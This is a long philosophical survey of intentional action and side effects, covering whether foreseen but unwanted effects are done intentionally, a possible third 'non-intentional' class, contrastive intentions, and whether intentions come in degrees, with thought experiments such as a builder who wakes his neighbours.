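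If someone asked him why he was waking the neighbours, he could not name anything he hoped to gain by it, but he also could not dismiss the question by saying that he didn't know he was doing it. He would probably say that the handrail had to be ready by morning, which explains why he was doing something that he knew would wake them. Because he has no reason for waking them, it is neither his end nor his means, and so he does not intend it. To conclude that he wakes them unintentionally, we would also have to assume that people do intentionally only what they have a reason to do, which the wider view denies.

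He would also have avoided waking them if he could, for example by using a silent drill if he'd had one in the van. But he would have avoided making the hole too if he could have glued the bracket to the wall, and nobody doubts that he intends to make the hole. So the fact that someone would have preferred another way of reaching the goal doesn't even show that an effect is unintended. A better version of the objection is that he would happily have carried out the very same plan if the neighbours had slept through it. This does distinguish the waking from the hole, but it shows only that he does not intend to wake them, which leaves open whether he wakes them intentionally.

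The objection has more force when an agent tries to prevent the effect. Duff describes a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient but offers his only chance of survival. If the patient dies, the surgeon has not killed him intentionally, because the aim of the operation was to prevent his death. An agent does not intentionally bring about an effect that defeats her purpose, even if she thought it likely. This limits the wider view, since the surgeon foresaw the patient's probable death.

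Other attempts at prevention are harder to classify. A terrorist who plants a bomb and then telephones a warning intends to explode it, if possible without killing anyone. Deaths would be a partial failure, but preventing them was not her main purpose, since she could have done that by staying at home. Duff thinks that whether she kills intentionally depends partly on how serious the harm is and how adequate her precautions were. The same seems true of the builder. If he wraps the drill in a blanket and works in short bursts, he has some grounds for saying he didn't wake the neighbours intentionally, but those grounds are weak if he knew the blanket was thin.

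These cases also raise the question of how sure the agent must be that the effect will occur. For Duff, someone foresees an effect as certain if he would be amazed if it didn't occur, as probable if he would bet on it, and as merely possible if he sees a real chance of it but expects it not to happen. Duff does not think that people intentionally bring about effects they foresee as merely possible, because it is then partly bad luck if those effects occur. He leaves it open whether they do so when the effect is probable. Someone who expects that harm will probably occur can hardly call it unlucky when it does, and merely hoping for the best does little to reduce his responsibility. But he might have refused to act if he had been certain of the harm, which suggests that he was not wholeheartedly willing to cause it.

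A more serious objection concerns trivial effects. Someone who crosses the lawn knows, if he thinks about it, that he is marking the snow, casting a shadow, bending his knees and wearing out his soles. It sounds absurd to say that he does all this intentionally. Unlike the others, this objection is about acting intentionally, not about intending, so distinguishing between the two does not answer it.

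One reply is that such statements are true but pointless. Duff explains the idea, which comes from John Searle, with an example of two speakers at a seminar. Ian is often drunk, so it can be helpful to say that he is sober today. Saying the same of Pat, who is always sober, would be misleading but still true. On this reply, people mark the snow intentionally whenever they know they are marking it, but we say so only when somebody had wanted the snow left smooth.

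The comparison with Pat is not entirely convincing. Someone asked whether Pat is sober can simply say yes, without any oddness. But many people asked whether the walker marked the snow intentionally would hesitate and say only that he knew he was marking it. Being asked gives them a reason to mention the matter, so something other than pointlessness seems to be causing the hesitation.

Duff answers that "intentionally" means more than "not unintentionally". It implies that the agent has something to answer for, and a walker who marks snow that no one cares about has nothing to answer for. This accounts for the countless trivial effects of what people do, but it gives up the strict dichotomy. The walker made no mistake, so on Duff's account he marks the snow neither intentionally nor unintentionally. Anyone who wants to keep just two classes must accept either that people do countless uninteresting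 things intentionally, or that they do them unintentionally while knowing that they are doing them. The first option seems much easier to accept.

Lastly, "he woke them intentionally" suggests that waking them was the point, but a speaker can cancel that suggestion. "He woke them intentionally, though only because he had to finish the job" is a little awkward but makes sense, whereas "He drilled in order to wake them, though he had no interest in waking them" contradicts itself. If purpose were part of the meaning of "intentionally", the first sentence should contradict itself too. So this objection, too, shows at most that the neighbours' waking was not intended. "He woke them unintentionally" is no less misleading, because it suggests that he did not realise what he was doing. It may be most natural to say that he woke them knowingly, which is one reason some philosophers would put such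 acts in a third class.

### Deciding on a side effect

The replies above rely heavily on the idea that a person can bring about an effect intentionally without intending it. The puzzle about careful deliberation casts doubt on whether such a person lacks the intention. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, derives the puzzle from two principles. According to Holistic Decisions, the conscientious builder decides on waking the neighbours as well as on drilling. According to Decision-to-Intention, a person intends to do whatever he decides to do. Together, these principles imply that the builder intends to wake the neighbours, so anyone who denies this must reject one of them.

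Harman later rejected Holistic Decisions. In *Change in View* (1986), he argued that decisions should be simple, because including side effects in them wastes mental effort when we can keep track of those effects in our beliefs. Stewart Goetz rejected it because he held that a decision includes only the features of an action that count in its favour, since only those features can explain why the agent chose it. On either view, the builder decides to drill and merely believes that he will wake the neighbours.

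Rozeboom thinks that believing an effect will occur is not enough, because the purpose of deliberating is to settle what to do. His example is a father who realises that he cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview, but finds the choice so uncomfortable that he treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts rather than chooses. He believes that the child will be left waiting, but he has not settled whether to leave the child there. To settle this, he has to become willing to leave the child waiting, and Rozeboom concludes that he must include doing so in his decision. This also explains why discovering a serious drawback after making a decision can reopen the question. If believing that the drawback will occur were enough to settle the matter, the discovery would settle it at once.

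This argument is more persuasive about what the father is willing to do than about what he decides to do. He does need to acknowledge and accept that he is leaving his child at school, but this acceptance might accompany his decision without being part of what he decides. Harman could then agree that the father is evading something and still say that he has decided only to attend the interview.

Rozeboom keeps Holistic Decisions and rejects Decision-to-Intention. Bratman had done the same in a later book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he argued that people choose between whole scenarios but their personal policies can exclude parts of a scenario from what they intend. A builder with a policy against disturbing people would decide on the whole scenario, including the noise, without intending to disturb anyone. Rozeboom replies that this works only for agents with a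 suitable policy. On Bratman's account, a builder without one would have no reason not to intend the whole scenario, but it seems just as clear that he need not intend to wake anyone.

Rozeboom's alternative begins earlier, while the agent is still deliberating. A woman is considering whether to ask for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade. She notices that the request would also distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work. She may even be pleased about this, but it would not be her purpose in asking. Rozeboom argues that since neither believing in an effect nor wanting it is enough to make it her end, she must already have a provisional intention to ask for the day off in order to see the parade, if she decides to ask. Once she decides to ask, this condition is met and she simply intends to ask in order to see the parade. Her final intention does not include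 the distraction because the provisional one never did.

The builder's case works the same way. While he deliberates, he provisionally intends to drill in order to finish the handrail. His decision covers everything he weighed, including the neighbours' sleep, but the content of his intention does not change. Adding waking the neighbours to it would be wasteful, because he would then have to watch for anything else he needed to do to wake them. Rozeboom adds in a note that people do intentionally whatever they "deliberately tolerate", a phrase he takes from Castañeda. If so, the builder's decision explains why he wakes the neighbours intentionally, even though he does not intend to wake them.

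However, deliberate toleration cannot be the only way of bringing about a side effect intentionally. A thoughtless builder may know that he will wake the neighbours but never consider whether that matters. If this meant that he did not wake them intentionally, he would benefit from not thinking about them. The wider view is more plausible if knowledge is enough and deliberation is only clearer evidence that the agent had it.

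### Intending one thing rather than another

In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2023) keeps all the claims in the puzzle, as well as the Simple View. Peet proposes that these claims appear to conflict because philosophers have misunderstood the structure of intention. Philosophers usually treat intending as a relation between an agent and an act, but Peet adds an alternative to the relation, so that a person intends to do one thing rather than another.

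Peet's main example is a version of Anscombe's pumper. A billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house. After starting, Ben discovers a family inside. He doesn't want to kill anyone, but he will lose the money if he stops, so he keeps pumping and the family dies. It seems true that Ben killed the family intentionally and false that he intended to kill them. But it also sounds right to say that he intended to kill them rather than stop pumping, and wrong to say that he intended to kill them rather than let them live.

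The first of these statements cannot just mean that Ben intended to kill the family and not to stop pumping, because that would imply that he intended to kill them. Peet compares intentions with preferences. A person who prefers tea must prefer it to something, and may prefer it to coffee without preferring it to water. Likewise, Ben is committed to killing the family rather than stopping, but not to killing them rather than letting them escape while he pumps. If they ran out of the house, he would let them go without having to change any of his intentions. Peet calls an intention "all-out" only if the commitment holds against every alternative, or at least every realistic one. When someone says simply that he intends to do something, we normally take him to have an all-out intention, which is why it sounds false that Ben intended to kill the family.

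Peet can therefore accept a version of each part of the puzzle. When Ben weighs the family's deaths and carries on, he makes a qualified decision, to kill them rather than stop pumping. A qualified decision leads to an equally qualified intention, and he never forms an all-out intention to kill. Peet can keep the Simple View as the claim that a person does something intentionally only if he intends to do it rather than some alternative. Similarly, the builder intends to wake the neighbours rather than leave the handrail unfinished, but he does not intend to wake them rather than let them sleep.

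Peet argues that such intentions need not combine into the all-out intention that the account is meant to avoid. Suppose a man goes out in his best suit in wind and rain. He intends to use his umbrella rather than get wet, and to wear his ugly coat rather than get wet, but he doesn't intend to do both. Once the umbrella has kept him dry, he no longer needs to act on his intention about the coat. Peet says the same of Millie, who posts a bomb to a couple intending to kill one or the other. She intends to kill the husband rather than neither of them, and the wife rather than neither. If the husband opens the parcel and dies, she has killed him intentionally, though she never intended to kill him rather than his wife. This also answers the video-game argument, because the player can intend to hit each target rather than neither without intending to hit both.

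It is less obvious that these commitments count as intentions. Ben does not have to work out how to kill the family and makes no special effort to kill them, so his attitude fails two of Bratman's tests. Peet replies that the attitude poses a different practical problem, because killing people is hard for most of us. Ben will probably lose his nerve unless he finds a way to overcome his scruples, such as looking away or thinking about the money. Resolving to kill the family rather than stop might help him go through with it.

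But Ben's belief that the family will die could pose the same problem. To exclude this explanation, Peet changes the case so that Ben expects the family to smell the gas and escape, but resolves to keep pumping even if they stay. Ben then doesn't believe that they will die, yet he may still have to prepare himself. This does not quite exclude the explanation, because he still believes that they might die, and that belief, together with his determination to keep pumping, seems enough to make him look away. Peet also accepts that a reader may reserve "intention" for all-out intentions, in which case the Simple View is strictly false and only something close to it is true. Peet and Bratman would then agree about what Ben is committed to and that he kills intentionally, and would disagree only over whether to call his limited commitment an intention.

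### Exercising know-how

A different proposal locates the difference between intended and tolerated effects entirely outside the agent's attitudes. *Intended and Foreseen Unavoidable Consequences* begins with a bomber who knows that her bomb will destroy a munitions factory and kill twenty civilians. Either effect would end the war, the first by disabling the enemy and the second by terrorising them. She values both ways of ending the war equally, and she weighs the same considerations whichever she is pursuing. What, then, makes it true that she intends to destroy the factory but not to kill the civilians?

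According to the paper, she knows both how to destroy the factory and how to kill the civilians by pressing the trigger, but she exercises only the first piece of practical knowledge. If so, pressing the trigger is part of a larger process of destroying the factory, and she destroys it intentionally. The civilians die as a result, but pressing the trigger is not part of a process of killing them in the relevant sense. On this account, the builder also knows how to wake people with a drill but does not exercise that knowledge when he puts up the handrail.

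The proposal needs refining to handle flukes. Suppose someone types "a" as the start of the word "action", and a computer fault produces the whole word. He was exercising his knowledge of how to type the word, but he did not produce it intentionally, because the process did not match the full sequence of keystrokes he knew how to carry out. The paper therefore requires everything the agent does towards the result to match a complete specification of the know-how he is exercising.

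It is harder to explain what determines which know-how the bomber exercises, since she has both kinds and makes the same movement in either case. Saying that she exercises the knowledge of how to destroy the factory because that is what she is trying to do would explain know-how by intention, when the aim is to explain intention by know-how. The paper instead appeals to how reliably success would follow in similar circumstances, and describes the deaths as accidental in this sense. But in any similar situation in which the bomb destroyed the factory, it would also have killed the people inside, so by this measure their deaths were no more accidental than the factory's destruction.

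The account also assumes that an effect is intended if and only if the agent brings it about intentionally. The paper treats this as common ground, but Harman, Bratman and Duff all deny it. They could accept that know-how explains why the bomber intends to destroy the factory and still say that she kills the civilians intentionally because she knew they would die.

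## The view that some acts are neither intentional nor unintentional

Some philosophers say that the builder wakes the neighbours neither intentionally nor unintentionally, and they call the act "non-intentional". This avoids an awkward consequence of each dichotomy. If people do intentionally only what they plan, he wakes the neighbours unintentionally, although he knew he would. If people do intentionally whatever they knowingly do, he wakes them intentionally, although waking them served no purpose of his.

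Whether an act can be neither intentional nor unintentional depends on what the prefix "un-" means in "unintentional". Two terms are contradictories if exactly one of them must apply, and contraries if they cannot both apply but may both fail to. "Married" and "unmarried" are contradictories, since anyone who isn't married is unmarried. "Happy" and "unhappy" are contraries, since a person in no particular mood is neither. English uses the same prefix in both cases, so the form of the word "unintentional" doesn't show whether it is the contradictory of "intentional" or only a contrary. Those who hold that some acts are neither take it to be a contrary, like "unhappy".

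"Intentional" and "unintentional" are contraries, so an act could be neither, but this doesn't show that any act is. "Black" and "white" are also contraries, yet every square on a chessboard is one or the other. Defending a third class requires an example of an act to which neither word applies.

### Lowe on the die and the revolver

Lucky successes were an early candidate for acts that are neither intentional nor unintentional. In 1977 Ronald Butler set a problem for readers of the journal *Analysis*. If Brown throws a die hoping for a six and gets one, we do not say he threw the six intentionally. But suppose Brown puts one cartridge into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger, hoping to kill him. If Smith dies, we say Brown killed him intentionally, although the chance of success was one in six in both cases.

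*The Butler problem revisited* (Nadelhoffer, 2004) quotes E. J. Lowe's answer from his 1978 note "Neither intentional nor unintentional". Lowe thought that the moral difference between the cases explains why we describe them differently, but does not justify our doing so. In his view, the facts are otherwise parallel, so we are wrong to call the killing intentional. Brown throws the six merely "not-intentionally". It would be just as odd to say that he threw it unintentionally, as if the die had slipped out of his hand, because he was hoping for a six.

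Lowe later combined the two cases by making the die a bomb that will explode and kill Smith if and only if it lands on six. According to Davies's *Killing People Intentionally, by Chance*, Lowe suspected that people would call both the explosion and the killing intentional, but not throwing the six. This combination is strange because throwing a six is all it takes to explode the bomb.

Davies (1982), in *Intentionality*, objects that Lowe's solution abandons the basic idea that a person who does something because he intends to do it does it intentionally. If Brown means to kill Smith one way or another, and the revolver is only one opportunity, Davies thinks that he kills Smith intentionally. On Lowe's analysis, which does not refer to the agent's intentions, even this killing seemed to be neither intentional nor unintentional. That classification is not very convincing for a determined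 murderer who happens to choose an unreliable method. Lowe told Davies, however, that he was unsure how the analysis applied to such cases.

### The argument from tolerated effects

Tolerated effects provide a different argument, which does not depend on how much control the agent has. The builder could hardly have failed to wake the neighbours. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, quotes the version that Alfred Mele and Paul Moser published in 1994, which is about Harman's sniper. Applied to the builder, it runs:

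1. A person does something unintentionally only if he does it unknowingly, inadvertently or accidentally.
2. The builder wakes the neighbours in none of these ways, so he does not wake them unintentionally.
3. A person does something intentionally only if he aims at doing it, as an end or as a means to an end or part of one.
4. The builder does not aim at waking the neighbours, so he does not wake them intentionally.
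5. He therefore wakes them neither intentionally nor unintentionally.

The argument is valid, and it takes a premise from each dichotomy. Someone who thinks that we do something intentionally only if we plan to do it must reject step 1, and someone who thinks that we do intentionally whatever we knowingly do must reject step 3. Each side therefore has to deny a step that the other finds obvious, whereas Mele and Moser can accept both.

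People may resist the conclusion because it seems to excuse the builder. Mele also answered this worry, and Nadelhoffer traces the answer partly to a 1996 paper by Mele and Steven Sverdlik on intentional action and moral responsibility. In Mele's view, people tend to assume that anyone who is morally responsible for doing something did it intentionally. But a drunk driver who kills a family is responsible for their deaths and does not kill them intentionally. If the assumption is false, placing an act in the third class does not excuse anyone. Bratman and Duff both let responsibility influence what counts as intentional, which is unnecessary on this view. We can hold the builder responsible simply because he knew what the drill would do.

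Shepherd agrees with Mele and Moser that the sniper does not alert the enemy intentionally, because alerting them was not part of the sniper's plan. But Shepherd sees no need for a third class, and would be just as happy to say that the sniper knowingly caused the enemy to be alerted, "without saying anything about action". We can blame people for what they knowingly cause, so we may not need to classify the alerting as an action.

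This suggestion is simple but hard to maintain. "He woke the neighbours" seems to describe something the builder did, just as "he made a hole in the wall" does. If it does, we can still ask whether he woke them intentionally, and saying that he knowingly caused it does not answer that question.

### Two ways to keep the dichotomy

The simplest way to block the argument is to deny step 1 and say that "unintentional" just means "not intentional". The builder then wakes the neighbours unintentionally, but this sounds wrong, and the view has to explain why. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman make a point that may help. According to Knobe, they hold that when a speaker says someone did not do something intentionally, listeners tend to infer that the person is not to blame, unless the speaker adds otherwise. "He woke them unintentionally" might therefore be true but misleading, because it suggests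 an excuse that the builder doesn't have.

Davies's reply to Lowe suggests another explanation. Davies distinguishes our immediate reactions to cases from the deeper principles behind them, and points out that a reaction can be mistaken when the conditions in which a principle normally applies are missing. People who know what they are doing are usually doing it on purpose. So we may have learned to withhold the word "unintentional" whenever someone acts knowingly, and still do so in the unusual case where someone knowingly does something but not on purpose.

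However, if the oddity came only from a misleading suggestion, a speaker should be able to remove it by saying more. "He didn't wake them intentionally, though he knew perfectly well that he would wake them" sounds acceptable, at least to someone who thinks that acting intentionally requires a purpose. "He woke them unintentionally, though he knew perfectly well that he would wake them" still sounds wrong. If "unintentionally" meant no more than "not intentionally", the added words should help both sentences equally. This is some evidence that ignorance or accident is part of the meaning of "unintentionally", as step 1 requires. (The word "unintended" behaves differently. There is nothing odd about an unintended effect that the agent foresaw.)

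A philosopher can define "unintentional" to cover everything not done intentionally. Severing the cable and waking the neighbours are then both unintentional, but we will still want to distinguish what the builder did in ignorance from what he did knowingly. This philosopher and a believer in the third class agree that the builder knew he would wake the neighbours, was not aiming to, and did not do it intentionally. They disagree about little more than whether to call these two kinds of act separate classes or subclasses of the unintentional.

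The other dichotomist denies step 3 and says that "intentionally" merely suggests a purpose. This dispute is more substantial, because it is about whether the builder wakes the neighbours intentionally. Even philosophers who allow a third class can disagree about that. Duff's account puts the walker's marking the snow in the third class, but not the builder's waking the neighbours, because the builder had a reason not to wake them. Mele and Moser's reasoning puts both acts in the third class, because neither agent is aiming at the effect.

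### Mele's retraction

Mele and Moser presented step 3 as a claim about the ordinary concept of intentional action, so it can be tested against how people use that concept. In 2001 Mele still held that it is always wrong to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, notes that Mele retracted this view in response to an earlier version of the paper. The paper reports surveys in which most people said that a company chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, although the harm was only a side effect of making money and he did not care about it.

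According to Mele's earlier theory, people who give such answers call blameworthy acts intentional only because they assume that blame requires intention. If so, reminding them that this assumption is false should change their answers. Nadelhoffer later tested this with 40 undergraduates. As a reminder, they first read about the drunk driver, and 92 per cent said that he did not kill the family intentionally, although they gave him an average of 5.1 out of 6 for blame. They then read about a man who can detonate a bomb and kill someone only by rolling a six, and who succeeds. 47.5 per cent said that he rolled the six intentionally, compared with 55 per cent in an earlier group without the reminder. Nadelhoffer treats the two results as virtually the same. This counts against Mele's explanation, but only indirectly for side effects, because the man wants the six and merely lacks control over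 it.

Mele retracted the claim that people never bring about side effects intentionally, but they may still bring about some side effects neither intentionally nor unintentionally. Good side effects are perhaps the best examples. When the chairman's programme helped the environment instead of harming it, most people denied that he had helped it intentionally. But he had been told that it would help, so he did not help by mistake either. Nine years after the retraction, *Intentional, Unintentional, or Neither?* still gave side effects as one of the main reasons for taking a middle ground seriously.

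When a survey offers only "yes" and "no", someone who thinks that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly, but not exactly intentionally, cannot say so and may choose "yes" as the closer answer. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) found that people rarely described bad side effects as intentional once they could choose among several descriptions, which would support step 3. But in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler asked 67 people to rank four statements about the chairman, and about 52 per cent ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment both intentionally and knowingly and was to blame for it. Only about 21 per cent ranked first the statement that he harmed it knowingly, and was to blame, but did not harm it intentionally.

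So it is unclear whether people stop saying "intentionally" when they can say "knowingly" instead. Even those who prefer "knowingly" may also think that the chairman harmed the environment unintentionally. They would place his act in a third class only if they rejected both "intentionally" and "unintentionally".

### Three classes without a scale

The comparison with happiness may lead readers to think of the third class as a halfway point, so that the builder wakes the neighbours less intentionally than he makes the hole but more intentionally than he cuts the cable. People who are neither happy nor unhappy do fall in the middle of a scale, and someone can move along it gradually from misery to joy.

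Mele and Moser's argument does not support the view that such acts are partly intentional. They classify an act as neither intentional nor unintentional when the answers to two separate questions are both "no": whether the agent is aiming at it, and whether he is doing it unknowingly, inadvertently or accidentally. The builder isn't aiming at waking the neighbours at all, just as someone who abstains in a vote need not be half in favour of the motion. If he had been only fairly confident that the noise would wake them, and then became certain, it might be clearer that he does not wake them unintentionally, but he would be no closer to waking them on purpose.

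Some cases may be borderline, such as that of a builder who is only dimly aware that anyone lives next door. But a blurred boundary between two classes does not show that all three (intentional, unintentional and neither) fall in order on a single scale. A scale also does not require a third class, since a single cut-off on a graded quality such as control can divide acts into just two.

### What the third class explains

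Philosophers have put such varied acts in the middle that it is doubtful the class has any nature of its own. Lowe's dice player wants the six but cannot control the die, while the builder fully controls the drill but does not want to wake anyone. Shepherd quotes Santiago Amaya's suggestion that many small parts of a larger action are non-intentional when the agent is indifferent to them, even if they help him achieve his goal. Shepherd also quotes Brian O'Shaughnessy, who placed "senseless" movements, such as moving one's toes while reading, between intentional action and no action at all. The reader may suddenly notice that he has been moving his toes, so by Mele and Moser's standard he was probably doing it unintentionally.

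Shepherd also rejects O'Shaughnessy's middle ground. Shepherd counts a twitch as a trifling intentional action if it comes from the person's own urge, such as an urge to relieve discomfort, and as no action at all if it comes from noise in the motor system. On this approach, an act may seem to belong in the middle only because we do not yet know its causes. That is plausible for twitches, but it does not explain the builder's case, since we already know why he drilled and what he expected to happen.

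What we know about him also seems to explain everything that needs explaining. If the neighbours sleep through the noise, he does not drill again, because he was not aiming to wake them. He cannot plead ignorance, because he knew he would wake them. Saying that he woke them non-intentionally explains nothing further, and it is less informative than saying that he woke them knowingly but not on purpose, since "non-intentionally" could also describe a lucky throw of the die.

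The label can still prevent mistakes. Someone who believes there are only two classes may infer that the builder acted intentionally because he knew he would disturb people, and therefore that he wanted to disturb them. Or they may infer that he acted unintentionally because disturbing people was not his purpose, and therefore that it was an accident. A third class blocks both inferences, although someone who accepts only two can also avoid them by being careful about what "intentional" and "unintentional" imply.

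Someone who accepts the third class could define it more precisely by limiting it to things people do knowingly but without aiming at them. It would then include the builder's waking the neighbours and the walker's marking the snow, and we could say what its members have in common. But it would exclude the dice player's act, and Lowe's original case would need some other treatment.

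## The view that intentions come in degrees

Some philosophers argue that the state of intending comes in degrees, by analogy with belief. Many philosophers represent a person's confidence that something is true by a number between 0 and 1. If intentions are similar, a "partial intention" to go to the shop would be a less than full commitment to going.

A partial intention is different from a full intention to do part of a job, such as painting half the kitchen. It is also different from fully intending something while doubting that one will manage it. And someone who says she "strongly" intends to go may just mean that she would keep her intention in the face of strong reasons against it, as Lennertz (2023) points out in *Uncertainty and Intention*. The case for partial intentions therefore has to rest on behaviour that these more familiar variations don't explain.

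### Two plans for one end

Richard Holton argued for partial intentions in a 2008 article. Archer reproduces the article's central example in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*. A man will lose his borrowing privileges unless he returns or renews some overdue library books by the end of the day. He would prefer to drop them off on his way home, but he is going to a seminar first and knows that afterwards he may well cycle straight home, distracted by ideas. He could also renew the books online from home, but he would need his laptop, so he packs both the books and the laptop.

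The man in Holton's example seems entirely rational, but it is hard to say what he intends. He can't both return the books and renew them, so if he fully intended to do each, his intentions would be inconsistent. Yet, as with ordinary intentions, it would be irrational to keep the plan of returning the books but leave them in the office, or to keep the plan of renewing them but leave the laptop there. Holton concludes that he has two partial intentions. According to the abstract in Holton's *Bibliography*, these stand to full intentions much as partial beliefs stand to full beliefs. Partial beliefs needn't be consistent with one another, since someone can give rain a probability of 0.45 and no rain a probability of 0.55. Holton thinks partial intentions needn't be either.

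Holton defines an intention as partial if and only if it is designed to achieve some end and the agent has at least one alternative intention designed to achieve the same end. Strength is not part of this definition, and Holton does not assign numbers to partial intentions. If a man has alternative intentions to return his books and to renew them on his laptop, but the laptop breaks and he gives up on renewing, his intention to return them becomes a full one, even if he is no more determined to return them than before.

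Archer objects that Holton has only described the kind of case that partial intentions were supposed to explain. Someone can partially believe that she will be promoted without having a second attitude towards not being promoted, which may never have crossed her mind. If partial intention is like partial belief, it should not consist in having a second intention either.

### Describing the plans with full intentions

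Archer also argues that full intentions can account for the library case if we describe their content correctly. Archer proposes that the man intends to try to return the books and intends to try to renew them, which resembles Bratman's treatment of the video-game player. A single intention to return or renew the books would not explain why the man must pack the laptop as well, because he could fulfil it by packing only the books.

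Holton had anticipated this and thought it inaccurate. He sees no reason to speak of trying when the library is not under siege, and if the man gets home with the books still in his bag, he has not tried to return them. Archer answers that forgetfulness is as real an obstacle as a siege, and that people can intend to try something and then not try it, just as someone can intend to kick a ball and have a stroke before kicking it.

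Archer's explanation of why the man must pack both items requires a demanding notion of trying, on which a person who is trying to do something does everything in her power that she believes necessary. In Archer's example, a bidder at an auction has $500 but stops bidding on a vase when the price rises above $350, and at that point she has stopped trying to buy it. But if the man does everything in his power to return the books, he will almost certainly return them. He intends to go home and try to renew them only if he has forgotten to return them.

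In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of Holton's 2009 book of the same title, Ginet says that the man intends to return the books if he remembers and to renew them if he doesn't. Archer rejects a similar account, arguing that "renew them if I don't return them" is logically equivalent to "return them or renew them", which the intention to return them already covers. But the man packs the laptop because he knows he might not return the books even though he intends to, so Ginet's description seems adequate.

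Making the intentions conditional doesn't help when someone makes both attempts at once. Ginet imagines a person facing double doors that open only one way. She doesn't know which way, so she pushes one door and pulls the other. Ginet says the person fully intends to push and pull, and to open the doors by one of these actions. This intention explains why she uses both hands, which a bare intention to open the doors one way or the other would not.

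A different problem arises when someone has not yet decided which plan is better. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, describes a traveller who will go either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria held at the same time. The traveller expects to find out which trip is better, so he keeps both possible, even if this means making two sets of arrangements. Someone choosing between two equally good cookies, by contrast, need only intend to take one or the other. In Ferrero's view, the traveller has a single full intention with two stages. He is to pursue both trips until he learns which is better or can no longer pursue both, and then pursue only one. This intention never requires him to do the impossible, and when he drops the Austrian trip he is carrying out his intention rather than abandoning it.

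Holton argues that such complex intentions can't explain particular actions. Suppose a man wants to remove a fallen tree and might use a crowbar, a chainsaw or a rope, or call a tree company. Holton thinks the man phones the company because he partially intends to have it move the tree. Ferrero replies that an intention to keep all the options open explains the call just as well, because the man has to phone to keep that option open. This intention may also explain why he phones now, for instance because he will be busy fetching the chainsaw later. Holton could say that several partial intentions together explain the timing, but something would still have to coordinate them, and an ordinary intention to pursue the options in parallel seems suited to that. The two-plan cases therefore give little reason to believe in partial intentions.

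### The preface paradox for intention

In *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, Goldstein (2016) offers a different kind of case, in which the agent has many plans, no two of which conflict. The case adapts a well-known puzzle about belief. A historian believes every claim in her long book because she has checked each one carefully. But she knows that long books contain errors, so she admits in the preface that at least one claim is false. She seems rational, although her beliefs cannot all be true.

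In Goldstein's version, Susan is planning a trip to Europe and would like to visit twenty cathedrals, each of which charges for admission. She can afford only nineteen tickets. However, she is quite sure that a strike or a special event will keep her out of at least one cathedral, so she makes detailed plans for all twenty visits. The argument then runs:

1. For each of the twenty cathedrals, Susan intends to visit it.
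2. She also intends to miss at least one.
3. If rational agents must intend the combination of everything they intend (a norm called Agglomeration), she must intend to visit all twenty.
4. She would then intend to visit all twenty and intend not to, which is irrational.
5. But Susan is not irrational, so Agglomeration is not a genuine norm.

The second step is doubtful, because Susan isn't looking for a way to miss a cathedral and may merely expect to miss one. But the argument doesn't need this step, since she knows that she can't visit all twenty, and it is irrational to intend what one believes impossible.

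Another of Goldstein's examples avoids this doubt. Sam makes 100 carefully considered New Year's resolutions. An all-knowing demon tells her that at least one of them would turn out so badly that it would be better not to carry out all 100, and offers to thwart it without saying which. She accepts, and resolves not to press a button that would cancel the offer. She has now acted to ensure that one of her resolutions fails, but she still has good reason to intend each one.

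Someone might reply that Susan intends only to try to visit each cathedral, but Goldstein thinks this becomes less plausible as the number of plans grows, since it implies that she intends none of her twenty carefully planned visits. Goldstein instead proposes that intentions have degrees, that a rational agent's degrees obey the laws of probability, and that a person fully intends something when its degree is high enough. Under these laws, no degree is below 0, anything logically certain has degree 1, and the degree for "A or B" is the sum of the degrees for A and B when they cannot both be true.

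Suppose that Susan will miss exactly one cathedral and that each is equally likely to be the one she misses. Suppose also that her degree of intention to visit each cathedral equals her chance of visiting it, and that the threshold for a full intention is 0.875.

| What Susan might intend | Degree | Does she fully intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| To visit one particular cathedral | 19/20 = 0.95 | Yes |
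| To visit two particular cathedrals | 18/20 = 0.90 | Yes |
| To visit three particular cathedrals | 17/20 = 0.85 | No |
| To visit all twenty | 0 | No |
| To miss at least one | 1 | Yes |

The degrees are coherent, although the full intentions can't all be fulfilled. They also explain why Agglomeration seems right for two intentions and wrong for twenty, since each added intention may reduce commitment a little. But Susan would also count as rational if we rejected Agglomeration. Núñez's weaker norm forbids an intention only if having it would prevent the agent from achieving another end, so it permits her to intend each visit fully. The paradox is therefore better evidence against Agglomeration than for degrees of intention.

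### What the degrees would measure

Goldstein also explains degrees of intention in terms of dispositions, which themselves come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another, for example, and we can measure a glass's fragility by the proportion of relevant cases in which it would break. Following Bratman, Goldstein holds that someone who fully intends to do something is disposed to do it, to look for means to it, and not to reconsider it. The degree of an intention is a weighted sum of the strengths of these dispositions. Suppose that a woman would repaint her kitchen in 70 per cent of the relevant cases, look for paint and brushes in 90 per cent, and not reconsider in 80 per cent. With equal weights, she intends to repaint it to degree 0.8.

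Goldstein acknowledges that counting success this way causes trouble when a task is difficult. In the variant where the builder guesses where the post is, he might hit it one time in ten. Even if he always looks for means and never reconsiders, his degree of intention is only (0.1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.7, lower than the woman's, although he is fully committed to hitting the post. Goldstein suggests replacing the disposition to succeed with a disposition to try, but notes that this would complicate the argument that degrees of intention obey the laws of probability.

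That argument is open to doubt. Goldstein tries to show that each of a rational agent's dispositions obeys the laws, so their weighted sum does too. For the disposition to search for means, the argument assumes that any sufficient means to "A or B" is a sufficient means to A or a sufficient means to B. But tossing a coin is a sufficient means to its landing heads or tails, though not to either outcome alone. Jian has also questioned how closely the norms for degrees of intention resemble those for degrees of belief.

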